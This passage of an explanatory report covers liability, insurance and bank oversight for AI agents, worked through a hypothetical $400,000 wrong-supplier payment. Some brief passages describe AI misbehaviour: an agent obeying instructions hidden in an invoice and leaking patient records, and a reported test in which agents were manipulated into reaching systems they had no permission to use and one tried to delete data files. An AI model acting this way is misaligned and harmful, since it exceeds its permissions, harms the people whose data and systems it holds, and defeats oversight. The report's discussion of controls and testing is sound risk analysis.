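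The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used purely for professional purposes. It does not cover financial loss alone (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), so the refused borrower and a hospital that pays the wrong supplier could not rely on it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. Claimants who have only lost money therefore depend mainly on contract and national law.

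A company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, and it can't exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. A business that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it back on the market can also count as a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that merely using AI internally does not make a business a manufacturer. On that view, a claim against the hospital that used the dosing agent would have to rest on other law, such as negligence.

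### Transposition by December 2026

The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which was later corrected, according to Reed Smith.

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, twelve other countries had draft laws, and seven more had taken first steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Januschewsky reports that Germany published its law on 27 October, so at least four countries have now finished. Austria published a draft in October, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

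If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. Its courts must apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ in ways that matter for AI. Germany is keeping a defence for manufacturers who show that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Finland is not, so a vendor there could be liable even for a fault that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may let courts presume a defect when proving it is difficult but not "excessively" so. Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this.

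### A $400,000 payment to the wrong account

The invoice agent shows how a loss passes through a contract. Suppose an American hospital uses such an agent and owes a supplier $400,000. The agent confuses the supplier with a former one with almost the same name, and proposes paying the money into the former supplier's account. The approval screen shows the right name but not the account number, and the accounts manager approves the payment. The recipient withdraws the money and disappears. The hospital still owes its current supplier, so it has lost $400,000.

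In the contract, the vendor promises that the agent will pay only the supplier named on the invoice. The contract also limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, or $120,000. If the hospital proves that the vendor broke its promise, it recovers $120,000 of its $400,000 loss and bears the other $280,000 unless another claim succeeds. If it cannot prove a breach, it bears the full $400,000.

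**Who ignored a warning.** Suppose the vendor had warned customers about similar names and the hospital's IT staff did nothing. If the law governing the contract lets a court reduce damages for the hospital's share of the fault, *h*, the vendor pays the smaller of two amounts:

$120,000 or (1 − *h*) × $400,000

If a hospital is half to blame for a $400,000 loss and the vendor's liability is capped at $120,000, the vendor's payment depends on when the court applies the cap. If the court first reduces the damages for the hospital's fault, they fall to $200,000, and the vendor still pays $120,000. Under this method, the hospital's fault lowers the payment only if its share exceeds 70%. If the court applies the cap first and then halves the capped amount, the vendor pays $60,000.

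If other customers had reported the same error months before and the vendor did nothing, the hospital could argue gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care. Many contracts and some legal systems lift the cap on a vendor's liability in that case, so the hospital might recover all its losses. To prove gross negligence, the hospital would need the vendor's complaint records.

How much the hospital can recover depends partly on who changed the model. If the vendor installed a new model without the notice it had promised, it broke the contract again, but the liability cap still applies. If the hospital replaced the model or rewrote the agent's instructions against the vendor's advice, and caused the error by doing so, it probably recovers nothing. If the developer changed the model without telling the vendor, the hospital has no contract with the developer to rely on, and American courts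 often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The vendor could pursue the developer under their own contract, which may contain another cap. In each case, the outcome depends on whether the audit trail identifies the version that ran.

Responsibility also depends partly on who set the agent's permissions. Suppose the hospital had restricted payments to current suppliers, but the vendor's permission software did not apply the restriction. This breach is the easiest to prove, because the software is conventional and an engineer can read it line by line. If the finance director had instead allowed payments to any account on file, including old ones, the vendor would say that the agent acted within the hospital's limits. The hospital would reply that the vendor had still promised to pay the right supplier.

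| What the evidence shows | Vendor pays | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor broke its promise | $120,000 | $280,000 |
| The hospital also ignored a warning and was half to blame (cap applied last) | $120,000 | $280,000 |
| The same facts, but the court halves the capped amount | $60,000 | $340,000 |
| The vendor ignored earlier reports, and a court lifts the cap | $400,000 | $0 |
| The hospital's own change to the model caused the error | $0 | $400,000 |
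| The vendor's software did not apply the hospital's restriction | $120,000 | $280,000 |

The hospital could also try to recover its loss from the banks. In the United States, a receiving bank can usually rely on the account number even if the name does not match, unless it knows that the two identify different people. The hospital would therefore have to prove that the bank knew this. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses.

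British regulators have given no guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds a customer's limits, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026). The law firm suggests that regulators might copy the rules for people tricked into paying fraudsters. Under those rules, the customer's bank usually reimburses the customer up to £85,000 and splits the cost equally with the bank that received the payment. Even if regulators extended such a scheme to hospitals, it would cover only part of the loss an agent caused. Until regulators give guidance, Freshfields advises banks to share the risk with agents' developers by contract.

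### Control, prevention, benefit and ability to pay

The contract determines who pays, but the result may not be fair or sensible. Lawmakers, or companies negotiating a contract, could assign the loss in at least four ways.

Assigning responsibility according to what each party controls fits ordinary ideas of blame. The hospital answers for the permissions it gives the agent, the vendor for the product and the developer for the model. But when several parties influenced an error, they may spend more on experts to determine fault than the loss is worth.

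One approach, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, puts the loss on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The American Medical Association has proposed a similar principle for clinical AI. Suppose the vendor could add a reliable check of account names for $200,000, while each of its 500 customers would have to spend $5,000 a year on telephone calls, or $2.5 million a year in total. The vendor should bear the loss so that it has a reason to add the check. If the error happened because a hospital had left old accounts on file, the hospital should pay, because deleting them would have been cheaper still.

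The cap weakens the vendor's incentive to pay for the check. If one customer a year loses $400,000 this way, a vendor with full liability recovers the cost of the check in six months. With liability capped at $120,000, it takes twenty months. The vendor may reply that full liability would raise its fees, and that some hospitals would rather pay less and bear more of the risk.

The argument for assigning the loss by benefit is that those who profit from a risk should not leave others to pay for it. This argument is strong when the victim is a patient who had no say in using the agent, but weaker between two businesses that both profit. If the hospital saves $360,000 a year with the agent and the vendor earns $40,000 from the contract, the hospital would bear 90% of the loss under this rule, even if the vendor could have prevented it more cheaply.

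Making the richest party pay regardless of its conduct would give everyone else less reason to be careful. It works better to require whoever is liable to have enough money or insurance to cover the damages.

For losses between businesses, the best starting point is to hold responsible the one that could have prevented the harm, since this reduces future accidents and often requires less evidence about the model. An injured patient should not have to work out which business that was. It would be fairer to let the patient claim the full amount from either the hospital or the manufacturer, and have those two divide the cost between them.

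None of the four approaches gives a good reason to make the accounts manager pay the $400,000. The manager did not design the screen that hid the account number, could not have prevented the error as cheaply as the vendor, gained little from the agent and almost certainly does not have the money.

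## Insuring the actions of AI agents

A hospital that might have to bear $280,000 of a $400,000 loss can pay an insurer a smaller, fixed amount each year to take over that risk. The insurer pools premiums from its customers to pay the few who suffer a loss. Insurance also makes it more likely that whoever is liable can pay an injured patient or an unpaid supplier.

### What makes a risk insurable

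A risk is insurable to the degree that an insurer can define, price and pool it. The definition must allow both the insurer and the policyholder to tell whether a loss has happened. For example, a policy could define a loss as the agent paying an account that does not belong to the supplier on the invoice, but "the agent performed badly" would be too vague.

The insurer also needs enough data to estimate how often losses occur and what they cost. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 claim-free customer-years, such as 100 customers for three years, to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a loss is below 1%. After three years, most of those customers would be running different models.

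Insurance must not create moral hazard, where customers become much less careful because they are covered. It also should not attract mainly careless customers. If an insurer charges every hospital the same average premium, a hospital that never tests its AI agent will find the insurance cheap, while one that tests thoroughly may decide not to buy it.

Finally, the losses must not all arrive together. A fire insurer avoids covering every house in the same street.

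*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, applies a longer test, the nine Berliner criteria. It concludes that generative AI fails three of them outright: insurers cannot establish the largest possible loss or how often losses occur, and they know far less than their customers about the systems in use. This conclusion covers generative AI as a whole, but a deployer can make a particular agent easier to insure. The invoice agent cannot pay more than €60,000 a day without approval, which gives an insurer an upper limit on one day's unapproved payments.

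### A thousand customers and one model

In its simplest form, a premium is

premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of capital + profit

Capital is the money an insurer holds to pay claims in a bad year. The investors who provide it want a return, which customers pay for through their premiums.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $200,000 loss from an AI agent. It expects 10 claims a year, costing $2 million, or $2,000 per customer. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is

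√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1 claims

An insurer that could pay 20 claims would have enough money in more than 99.8% of years.

Now suppose all the customers use one model that either works for everyone or fails for everyone. The insurer still expects an average of 10 claims a year, but each year it has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000 claims costing $200 million. The table assumes expenses of $500 and a profit of $100 per customer, and investors who want 8% a year on their capital.

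| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 claims | 99.5 claims |
| Money needed for a bad year | $4 million | $200 million |
| Capital needed beyond the $2 million collected for claims | $2 million | $198 million |
| Cost of capital per customer | $160 | $15,840 |
| Premium | $2,760 | $18,440 |

Few businesses would pay $18,440 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $200,000. An insurer might be tempted to charge $2,760 instead and hold too little capital. It would probably look very successful, because it would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim.

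Insuring more customers helps only if their failures are independent. If they are, expanding to 4,000 customers reduces the standard deviation from 31% of expected claims to 16%. If all the customers depend on the same model, the standard deviation remains about ten times the expected number of claims.

Real agents fall between these cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three developers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. If the 1,000 customers were split evenly among three models that failed independently, a single failure would cost about $67 million and the premium would be roughly $7,800. Many companies that build agents keep a second developer's model as a backup. This helps if the first model goes offline, but it helps less if that model starts giving plausible wrong answers, because nothing triggers the switch.

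### Gaps and overlaps in ordinary policies

Most businesses that use agents already have several kinds of insurance. Errors-and-omissions (E&O) policies cover claims that a company's services or products caused a client financial loss, and malpractice policies cover claims over injuries caused by clinicians. Cyber policies cover security breaches and, often, system outages. General liability policies cover bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation. The events in the table are invented.

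| Event | Cover that might apply | Possible gap or overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $400,000 to the wrong supplier. | The vendor's E&O policy | It pays only what the vendor owes, which the contract may cap. The hospital's cyber policy may not apply, because nobody broke into a system. |
| The agent follows instructions hidden in an invoice and sends patient records to a fraudster. | The hospital's cyber policy and the vendor's E&O policy | Both may apply, and the insurers may dispute who pays first. |
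| The agent prepares an excessive dose and a patient is injured. | The hospital's malpractice policy | The policy may cover only treatment by clinicians, and general liability policies often exclude professional services. |
| The agent tells other companies that a solvent supplier is bankrupt. | General liability | E&O cover may overlap with it, or an AI exclusion may remove it. |

The law firm Ropes & Gray confirms the gap in the first row, saying that an erroneous AI output will not usually trigger a cyber policy. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that agents also make it harder to say what counts as a hack, and that insurers are changing their policies. The insurer Chubb tells brokers to ask which policy applies when AI output causes a customer's loss. Malpractice insurers can close the gap in the third row by naming the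 AI system in the policy, as one has done for Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions in Utah.

### The exclusions available since January 2026

Older policies generally cover some AI losses because they do not mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to the "silent" cover for hacking that insurers found in their ordinary policies twenty years ago and then began to exclude.

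American insurers can now do the same for AI using standard wording. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms on which most general liability insurers base their policies. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025).

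The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An agent built on a language model fits that definition. Trout and colleagues consider the definition workable for an exclusion, but object that it groups systems that return text with agents that plan and act, even though the two carry different risks.

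The words "arising out of" may cause more disputes than the definition. Suppose an agent schedules floor cleaning during visiting hours, a cleaner forgets to put out a warning sign, and a visitor slips. The insurance broker Gallagher warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. An insurer could therefore refuse to pay, even though most people would blame the missing sign. The hospital would reply that courts usually interpret unclear exclusions in the customer's favour.

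Neither form makes much difference to whether the $400,000 payment is insured, because general liability policies do not normally cover purely financial losses. Exclusions in professional liability (E&O) policies would matter more. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites research by the broker Willis, which found that during 2025 professional liability insurers went from not addressing AI in their policies to either covering it explicitly or adding absolute exclusions.

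Nobody yet knows how many policies contain the exclusions. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for permission to use AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. Insurers with permission do not have to add an exclusion. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026), the extent of their use might not become clear until policies come up for renewal. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, November 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that most companies that have lost AI cover do not know it. The claim is hard to check, and Kenneally's company sells data to help insurers price AI risks. A customer can find out whether its own policy has an exclusion by reading the endorsements at renewal.

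### Policies written for AI

There is a small market for insurance that explicitly covers AI. Armilla, which arranges insurance on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, says it launched the first such liability policy in April 2025. The policy pays customers' legal costs and liabilities when an AI system causes damage by failing to perform as intended or making critical errors. To show that an agent did not perform "as intended", a hospital needs a record of what it intended, such as a tested error rate or a written rule about whom the agent may pay. The policy would probably not cover the $400,000 in the earlier example, because the hospital lost its own money and did not become liable for someone else's loss.

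In January 2026 Armilla (2026) raised its limit to $25 million per organisation and extended its cover for autonomous agents. The next month it launched a joint arrangement with the insurer Chaucer. Chaucer's policies pay first for breaches, outages and failures of technology services, and Armilla's policy pays for AI-specific liability. Agreeing on this division in advance should shorten disputes, though the insurers could still disagree when an agent follows a fraudster's hidden instruction, which is arguably both a breach and an AI failure.

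According to CSIS, the reinsurer Munich Re evaluated an AI tool that screens mortgages and covers its performance. A performance guarantee typically pays when measured results fall below an agreed level, so the customer does not have to wait for anyone to sue. Such guarantees suit tasks with a measurable error rate better than open-ended work by an agent.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with its own standard for agents, AIUC-1, which it presented as "SOC-2 for AI agents", after a widely used type of security audit (Insurance Journal (2025)). *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional profile by whyyoushouldjoin, says the cover includes losses from false outputs, leaked data and faulty tool actions. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on AI policies at $50 million, roughly a tenth to a hundredth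 of what the largest companies will need.

These policies may still exclude a failure that affects many customers at once. Trout and colleagues say that insurers currently manage that risk with low limits and with exclusions for losses that originate in the developer's model, such as those from large outages. The exclusions protect the insurer from a year of $200 million in losses, but they leave each customer without cover when the same failure hits thousands of others.

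It is also hard to apply. If the invoice agent confuses two suppliers, the cause could be the model, the vendor's instructions or an out-of-date supplier file. An investigator might run the same request on the model alone, then check what the agent's search tool returned. Without a log of the original request and the model version, neither side can prove much, and they end up arguing about the evidence instead of the policy's wording.

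### What underwriters want to see

An underwriter decides whether to insure a customer and at what price. Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters ask whether an AI agent only recommends actions or also carries them out, how open-ended its task is, who manages its risks and what powers that person has. They also recommend that underwriters look for test results from before deployment, incident logs from afterwards, access controls, a way to restore an earlier version, and figures on how often human reviewers override the agent. Insurers' actual requirements vary. CSIS reports that the insurer Beazley, for instance, asks structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

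One suggested question is whether staff know the "rule of two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted material, access private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. The invoice agent does all three, since it reads suppliers' emails, opens the hospital group's purchase orders and sends money. An underwriter could ask the group to have a separate program extract the figures from each invoice, so that the paying agent never reads the supplier's text.

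Tests can partly replace missing loss data. Trout and colleagues suggest measuring how often an agent fails at its normal work to estimate the probability of a loss, and having specialists attack it to estimate how severe a loss could be. They would then multiply probability, severity and amount of use, and adjust the result for the system's safeguards, the sector and the risk of shared failure. Unlike old claims, which come from other companies' older agents, the tests measure the agent the customer uses now. But an insurer can't treat a test's error rate as a claims rate, because staff may catch an error, a bank may return the money, or an injured person may never sue.

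AIUC-1 requires agents to pass tests that AIUC repeats every quarter, and has specific controls for false outputs, such as filters that compare an answer with its sources. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent and does not mention hallucinations. This comparison is from Trout and colleagues, three of whom, including the lead author, disclose that they work for AIUC. AIUC also writes the standard and sells the insurance, so it earns money when agents pass. It has a reason to be strict because it loses money if certified agents cause too many claims, but those claims may arrive years after the fees. AIUC-1 does not cover controls at the developers and cloud companies behind an agent, so a certificate is weak evidence about the chance that a thousand certified agents will fail on the same day.

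### The 978% rise in lawsuits

Insurers and journalists often support the case for AI cover by citing a 978% rise in American lawsuits over generative AI, which they sometimes attribute to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The figure appears in Hill and Pocock's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report for the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, written in association with MIT and the company Testudo. CSIS attributes the litigation data to Testudo. Testudo provides AI liability cover, according to the Royal Gazette, so it benefits if businesses worry about being sued. Gallagher uses MIT's AI Incident Tracker elsewhere, but that database covers incidents rather than lawsuits.

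Sources differ on when the count of AI lawsuits starts. Captive.com's summary, *Gallagher Re*, describes more than 700 cumulative lawsuits between 2020 and 2025. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) starts the count in 2021, and Intelligent Insurer's *US GenAI lawsuits surge nearly 1000% from 2012 to 2025* (2026) starts it in 2012, probably by transposing two digits. If the increase of nearly 1000% refers to the cumulative total, that total started at about 65 lawsuits. A cumulative total also can't fall, even in a year when fewer people sue. Trout and colleagues cite some 800 consumer lawsuits in 2025 alone, so the sources evidently disagree on what counts as an AI lawsuit.

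The growth is probably real, but it does not show that each use of AI has become riskier. AIUC estimates that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, which would mean about 80% fewer incidents per use by 2025. Trout and colleagues warn that these data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and that the worst incidents are becoming more serious. The lawsuit total is of little use for pricing cover for an invoice agent, because it includes disputes such as copyright claims against developers, which have almost nothing to do with the risk of paying the wrong supplier.

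### Insurers as private regulators

CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI in the United States. It argues that companies often cannot operate without cover, so they accept the safety conditions insurers attach to it. American fire insurers founded the body that drafts model fire codes, and they helped set up Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment.

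But insurance can make a customer less careful. Suppose a hospital could spend $600 a year on a program that halves its chance of a $200,000 loss, from 1% to 0.5%. Without insurance, the program would reduce its losses by an average of $1,000 a year, so it should buy it. With full cover at a fixed premium, the hospital would save nothing. If it had to pay the first $50,000 of any loss itself, it would save an average of $250 a year, still less than the program's price. The program would be worth buying again if the insurer checked for it and took $1,000 off the premium. Insurance therefore needs some form of inspection to improve safety, and this costs money.

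Insurance can even make a company more careful than it would be without it. A small vendor with $1 million in assets has little more financial reason to prevent a $10 million accident than a $1 million one, because either would bankrupt it. Its insurer would have to pay the rest, up to the policy limit, and so has a reason to insist on better safeguards. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can contribute most where such distorted incentives are strong, particularly for catastrophes that do not mainly harm a company's own customers. However, insurers tend to exclude those losses.

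Evidence from cyber insurance is mixed on whether insurers improve their customers' security. Tech Policy Press credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a standard precaution. Trout and colleagues agree that insurers spread it but think they did so late. When insurers were competing hard for customers, an insurer that demanded better security could lose business to one that did not. After ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021, insurers raised their premiums sharply.

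Trout and colleagues also point to the best-performing quarter of large American cyber insurers, which paid out an average of 29% of premiums in claims and related costs. The gap between this group and the worst-performing quarter grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the surge. They infer that good insurers reduce their customers' losses, but an insurer that rejects badly protected companies would also pay fewer claims, without making any company safer. A German survey found that insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% in the economy as a whole, but businesses that buy insurance may be more careful to begin with.

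Insurance against crime may also lead criminals to demand larger ransoms from companies whose insurers will pay them. This matters more for attacks on agents than for agents' own mistakes.

After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists set up a programme to pool confidential claims and use them to develop safer practices. Anaesthetists who adopted these practices paid 15% to 25% less in premiums. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say that many regard the programme as a major cause, though equipment also improved over the same period. Insurers could pool reports of AI agents' errors in the same way, but each may prefer to keep its data as an advantage over competitors.

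An insurer's interests can also conflict with accountability. It wants to limit what its customer has to pay, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information as protection against lawsuits. A hospital that openly reports an agent's near miss may help other hospitals but also give a claimant evidence to use against it.

Insurers' incentives also depend on the law. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) observe that California's S.B. 53 requires large AI companies to report risks but does not focus on making them liable for harm. Where nobody is liable, a liability insurer has nothing to pay and little reason to demand precautions. The same is true when losses are too small to sue over. If a bank's agent wrongly refuses a thousand small loans and no applicant makes a claim,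 the bank's premium will not rise.

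## Banks and other financial firms

A bank's own risk staff and its supervisors should notice an agent's mistakes, even where an insurer has little reason to demand precautions. Banks have relied on credit scores and trading models for decades, and they are now trying to fit agents into the controls they built for those tools.

### Three lines of control

Most large banks divide oversight among three groups, known as lines of control or lines of defence. The first line is the business unit that uses a system. It owns the system, earns money from it and answers for its daily results. The second line is independent risk and compliance staff, who set standards, test the system and can object to its use. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two have done their work and reports to the board's audit committee.

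Suppose the bank in the loan example has an agent collect applicants' documents and a scorecard make the decision. The three groups might divide the work like this:

| Group | Before the agent starts | While it works | After it uses an out-of-date credit file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer lending | Names an owner and defines the task and permitted tools | Watches error rates and complaints | Reconsiders the loan and looks for similar cases |
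| Independent risk staff | Test the agent on past applications and set conditions for its use | Check that it still meets the conditions | Decide whether it may continue, and within what limits |
| Internal audit | Checks that the tests took place and that someone acted on them | Samples the other groups' work | Finds out why neither group noticed sooner |

The head of consumer lending may earn a bonus for making more loans, so someone without that bonus should judge whether the agent is good enough to launch. The June 2026 draft guidance of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes firms applying the same idea after launch, when they assign monitoring to staff who did not design the system.

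Sign-off by several groups fails if each group relies on another's signature. At Knight Capital, for example, the signed statements were based on reviews that had never covered the possibility of a malfunction.

### Validation and effective challenge

Much of the second line's work on models is validation, which means checking whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other American regulators in April 2026, divides validation into examining the model's design, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it as conditions change. For example, if a scorecard predicts that 4% of a group of borrowers will default and 7% do, the bank may need to recalibrate the scorecard.

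Validation is of little use if nobody acts on it, so the three regulators also describe "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get them corrected.

An agent is harder to validate because it has no single fixed output to compare with reality. The agent in the loan example chooses which files to open, in what order, and when to stop looking. If it has six tools and takes ten steps, it could in principle use them in about 60 million sequences (6¹⁰). Two more tools would raise the number above a billion (8¹⁰). Most of those sequences make no sense and will never occur. But a new tool can also change how the agent uses the old ones, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

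A bank can validate parts of an AI agent's work on loan applications if it defines them narrowly. For example, a validator can check a sample of applicants' files to see whether each contained the latest credit report. It is much harder to score how well the agent investigated an application, and two experienced loan officers might disagree.

Effective challenge also becomes harder:

- A validator trained in statistics may know little about software permissions or hidden instructions in documents, and the vendor may not disclose how its product works.
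- The employees who understand the agent best may be the ones who built it.
- A validator with the standing to block the bank's own models may have no say when a vendor replaces the model behind an agent.

A contract that requires notice of changes can solve part of the last problem.

The regulators accept that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validation is complete, for instance to meet an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This exception is sensible for a model that changes every few years. But if an agent changes every month and validation takes six weeks, each version will be replaced before its validation is complete, and the bank will always be relying on the exception.

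Validators must also consider models together, because several may share the same data or methods. A bank's inventory of agents should therefore list each agent's underlying model, so that the bank can see how many agents a single fault or update would affect.

### American guidance that leaves agents out

Until April 2026, American banks followed SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011. The definitions of validation and effective challenge given above come from its replacement, SR 26-2. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it.

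SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the Federal Reserve and the other regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave each bank to choose suitable controls for these systems through its general risk management. The guidance still covers older kinds of AI.

In the loan example, SR 26-2 covers the scorecard but not the agent that supplies its data, even though the agent entered the wrong debts. A careful validator might still find the fault, because model testing includes assessing the quality of the inputs. But a bank could test the scorecard's inputs once, on historical data that people had collected, and never examine the agent that now collects them.

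The exclusion matters less because the guidance is not binding. The regulators say that failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Agents are subject to the same general law, so an examiner can ask how a bank decided which controls an agent needed and whether those controls work. The OCC's November framework for examiners did not change that. The regulators also promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, which would collect views rather than set standards.

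A reasonable argument for waiting is that detailed rules for the agents of April 2026 might already have been out of date by December. But waiting leaves every bank to work out its own approach, and a bank that wants to move quickly can choose weak controls without going against any specific guidance.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July for lighter regulation of low-risk AI, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman*. This makes sense for an agent that summarises meetings. But an agent's risk can change quickly if someone connects it to the payment system, so the bank has to reassess the risk whenever the agent's permissions change.

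### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final guidance

The FSB has gone further than the American regulators by addressing agents directly. It published a draft on 10 June and invited comments until 22 July (FSB, 2026). The final version followed on 15 October. Both versions contain 12 voluntary practices, on subjects from board strategy to outside suppliers.

The draft matched the form of oversight to the use. A person might approve every decision on health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed, but step into a chatbot's conversation only when a customer seems frustrated. For highly autonomous agents, people would set the limits on how freely the agents could act. The draft also covered how to shut a system down or gradually return its work to people, and how customers could appeal.

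Its controls were strictest where agents handle money. Firms could require one or two people to approve transactions above a set value, keep agents from using payment systems directly, and retain an audit trail of every transaction.

| Subject | June draft | Final guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Human approval for high-risk actions and for transactions above a set value | Clear, risk-based triggers for approval, with more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses |
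| Comparison with staff | Adapt human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees" | No such advice; firms should recognise that agents do not reason like people |
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The final version puts more emphasis on approval triggers than the draft, which already included one based on value. A trigger based on risk can catch payments that one based on value alone would miss. For example, a €900 payment to an account opened yesterday may deserve more attention than a €20,000 payment to the tax office. Risk-based triggers are also harder to write, because someone has to decide in advance what makes a payment risky.

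The FSB strengthened its advice because of comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the particular risks agents pose, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes other revisions, which concerned documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. It also reports a case study from the final version, in which a large life insurer tested its agents. Testers could manipulate the agents into attempting to reach systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. One company's test cannot show how common such behaviour is, but it is a good reason for firms to simulate attacks by fraudsters before putting agents into live use.

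The draft also addressed a weakness in the EU's AI Act, which does not prevent employers from rewarding reviewers for speed alone. The FSB suggested performance measures that reward good oversight decisions. It also suggested investigating reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends, or who override it so often that the agent must be faulty.

### Why "synthetic employees" was a poor model

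Some controls for employees also work for agents. A bank gives each employee a login, a manager and access to certain systems, and removes the access when the employee leaves. It can do the same for an agent.

Comparing an agent to a clerk becomes misleading when a control depends on how people behave. A new clerk who passes a six-month probation will probably work much the same way in the seventh month, while an agent may be running a different model by then. A clerk may also hesitate to follow a strange instruction for fear of losing the job. If a bank runs a thousand copies of an agent, all of them can make the same mistake at once, which a thousand clerks seldom do.

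JPMorgan Chase objected to the term "synthetic employee" in its response to the draft. It accepted that some methods of tracing an agent's actions resemble controls on employees, but wanted firms to focus on attribution, accountability and risk-based oversight. This approach was better because a record of who configured and approved an agent identifies a person who can answer for it, whereas a personnel file for the agent might suggest that the agent itself was at fault.

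The industry's other main concern was that voluntary practices might become rules. A global association of financial firms asked in its response for the practices to remain based on principles and proportionate to risk (GFMA, 2026). The FSB says it is not setting an international standard, but the law firm Linklaters suggests in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* that supervisors may come to use the practices as a benchmark. A bank that does not follow a voluntary practice should therefore be able to explain what it does instead.

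### Britain's senior managers

Britain goes further in making individuals responsible. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so a regulator can tell who was in charge of consumer lending or technology when something went wrong. Firms must also certify that certain other staff are fit for their jobs.

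The regulator can hold a senior manager liable for a failure only if it shows that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for the firm's obligations when it uses an agent, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

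The statement also covers companies outside banking. A technology company or social media platform might offer consumers an agent that compares loans, then add a feature that lets it take one out. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that such products could bring the company within financial regulation. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some may need authorisation from the start, while others may need it later because of how they develop. The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, borrow or invest quickly and on a large scale.

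Authorisation matters for accountability because the SMCR covers only regulated firms. A named manager has to answer for the loan agent if it belongs to a bank. If a technology company that needs no authorisation owns the agent, the customer may have a claim against the company, but the FCA cannot ask a senior manager there what reasonable steps they took. A company that adds features to its agent therefore has to check each time whether it now needs authorisation.

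### Reasonable steps without inspecting the model

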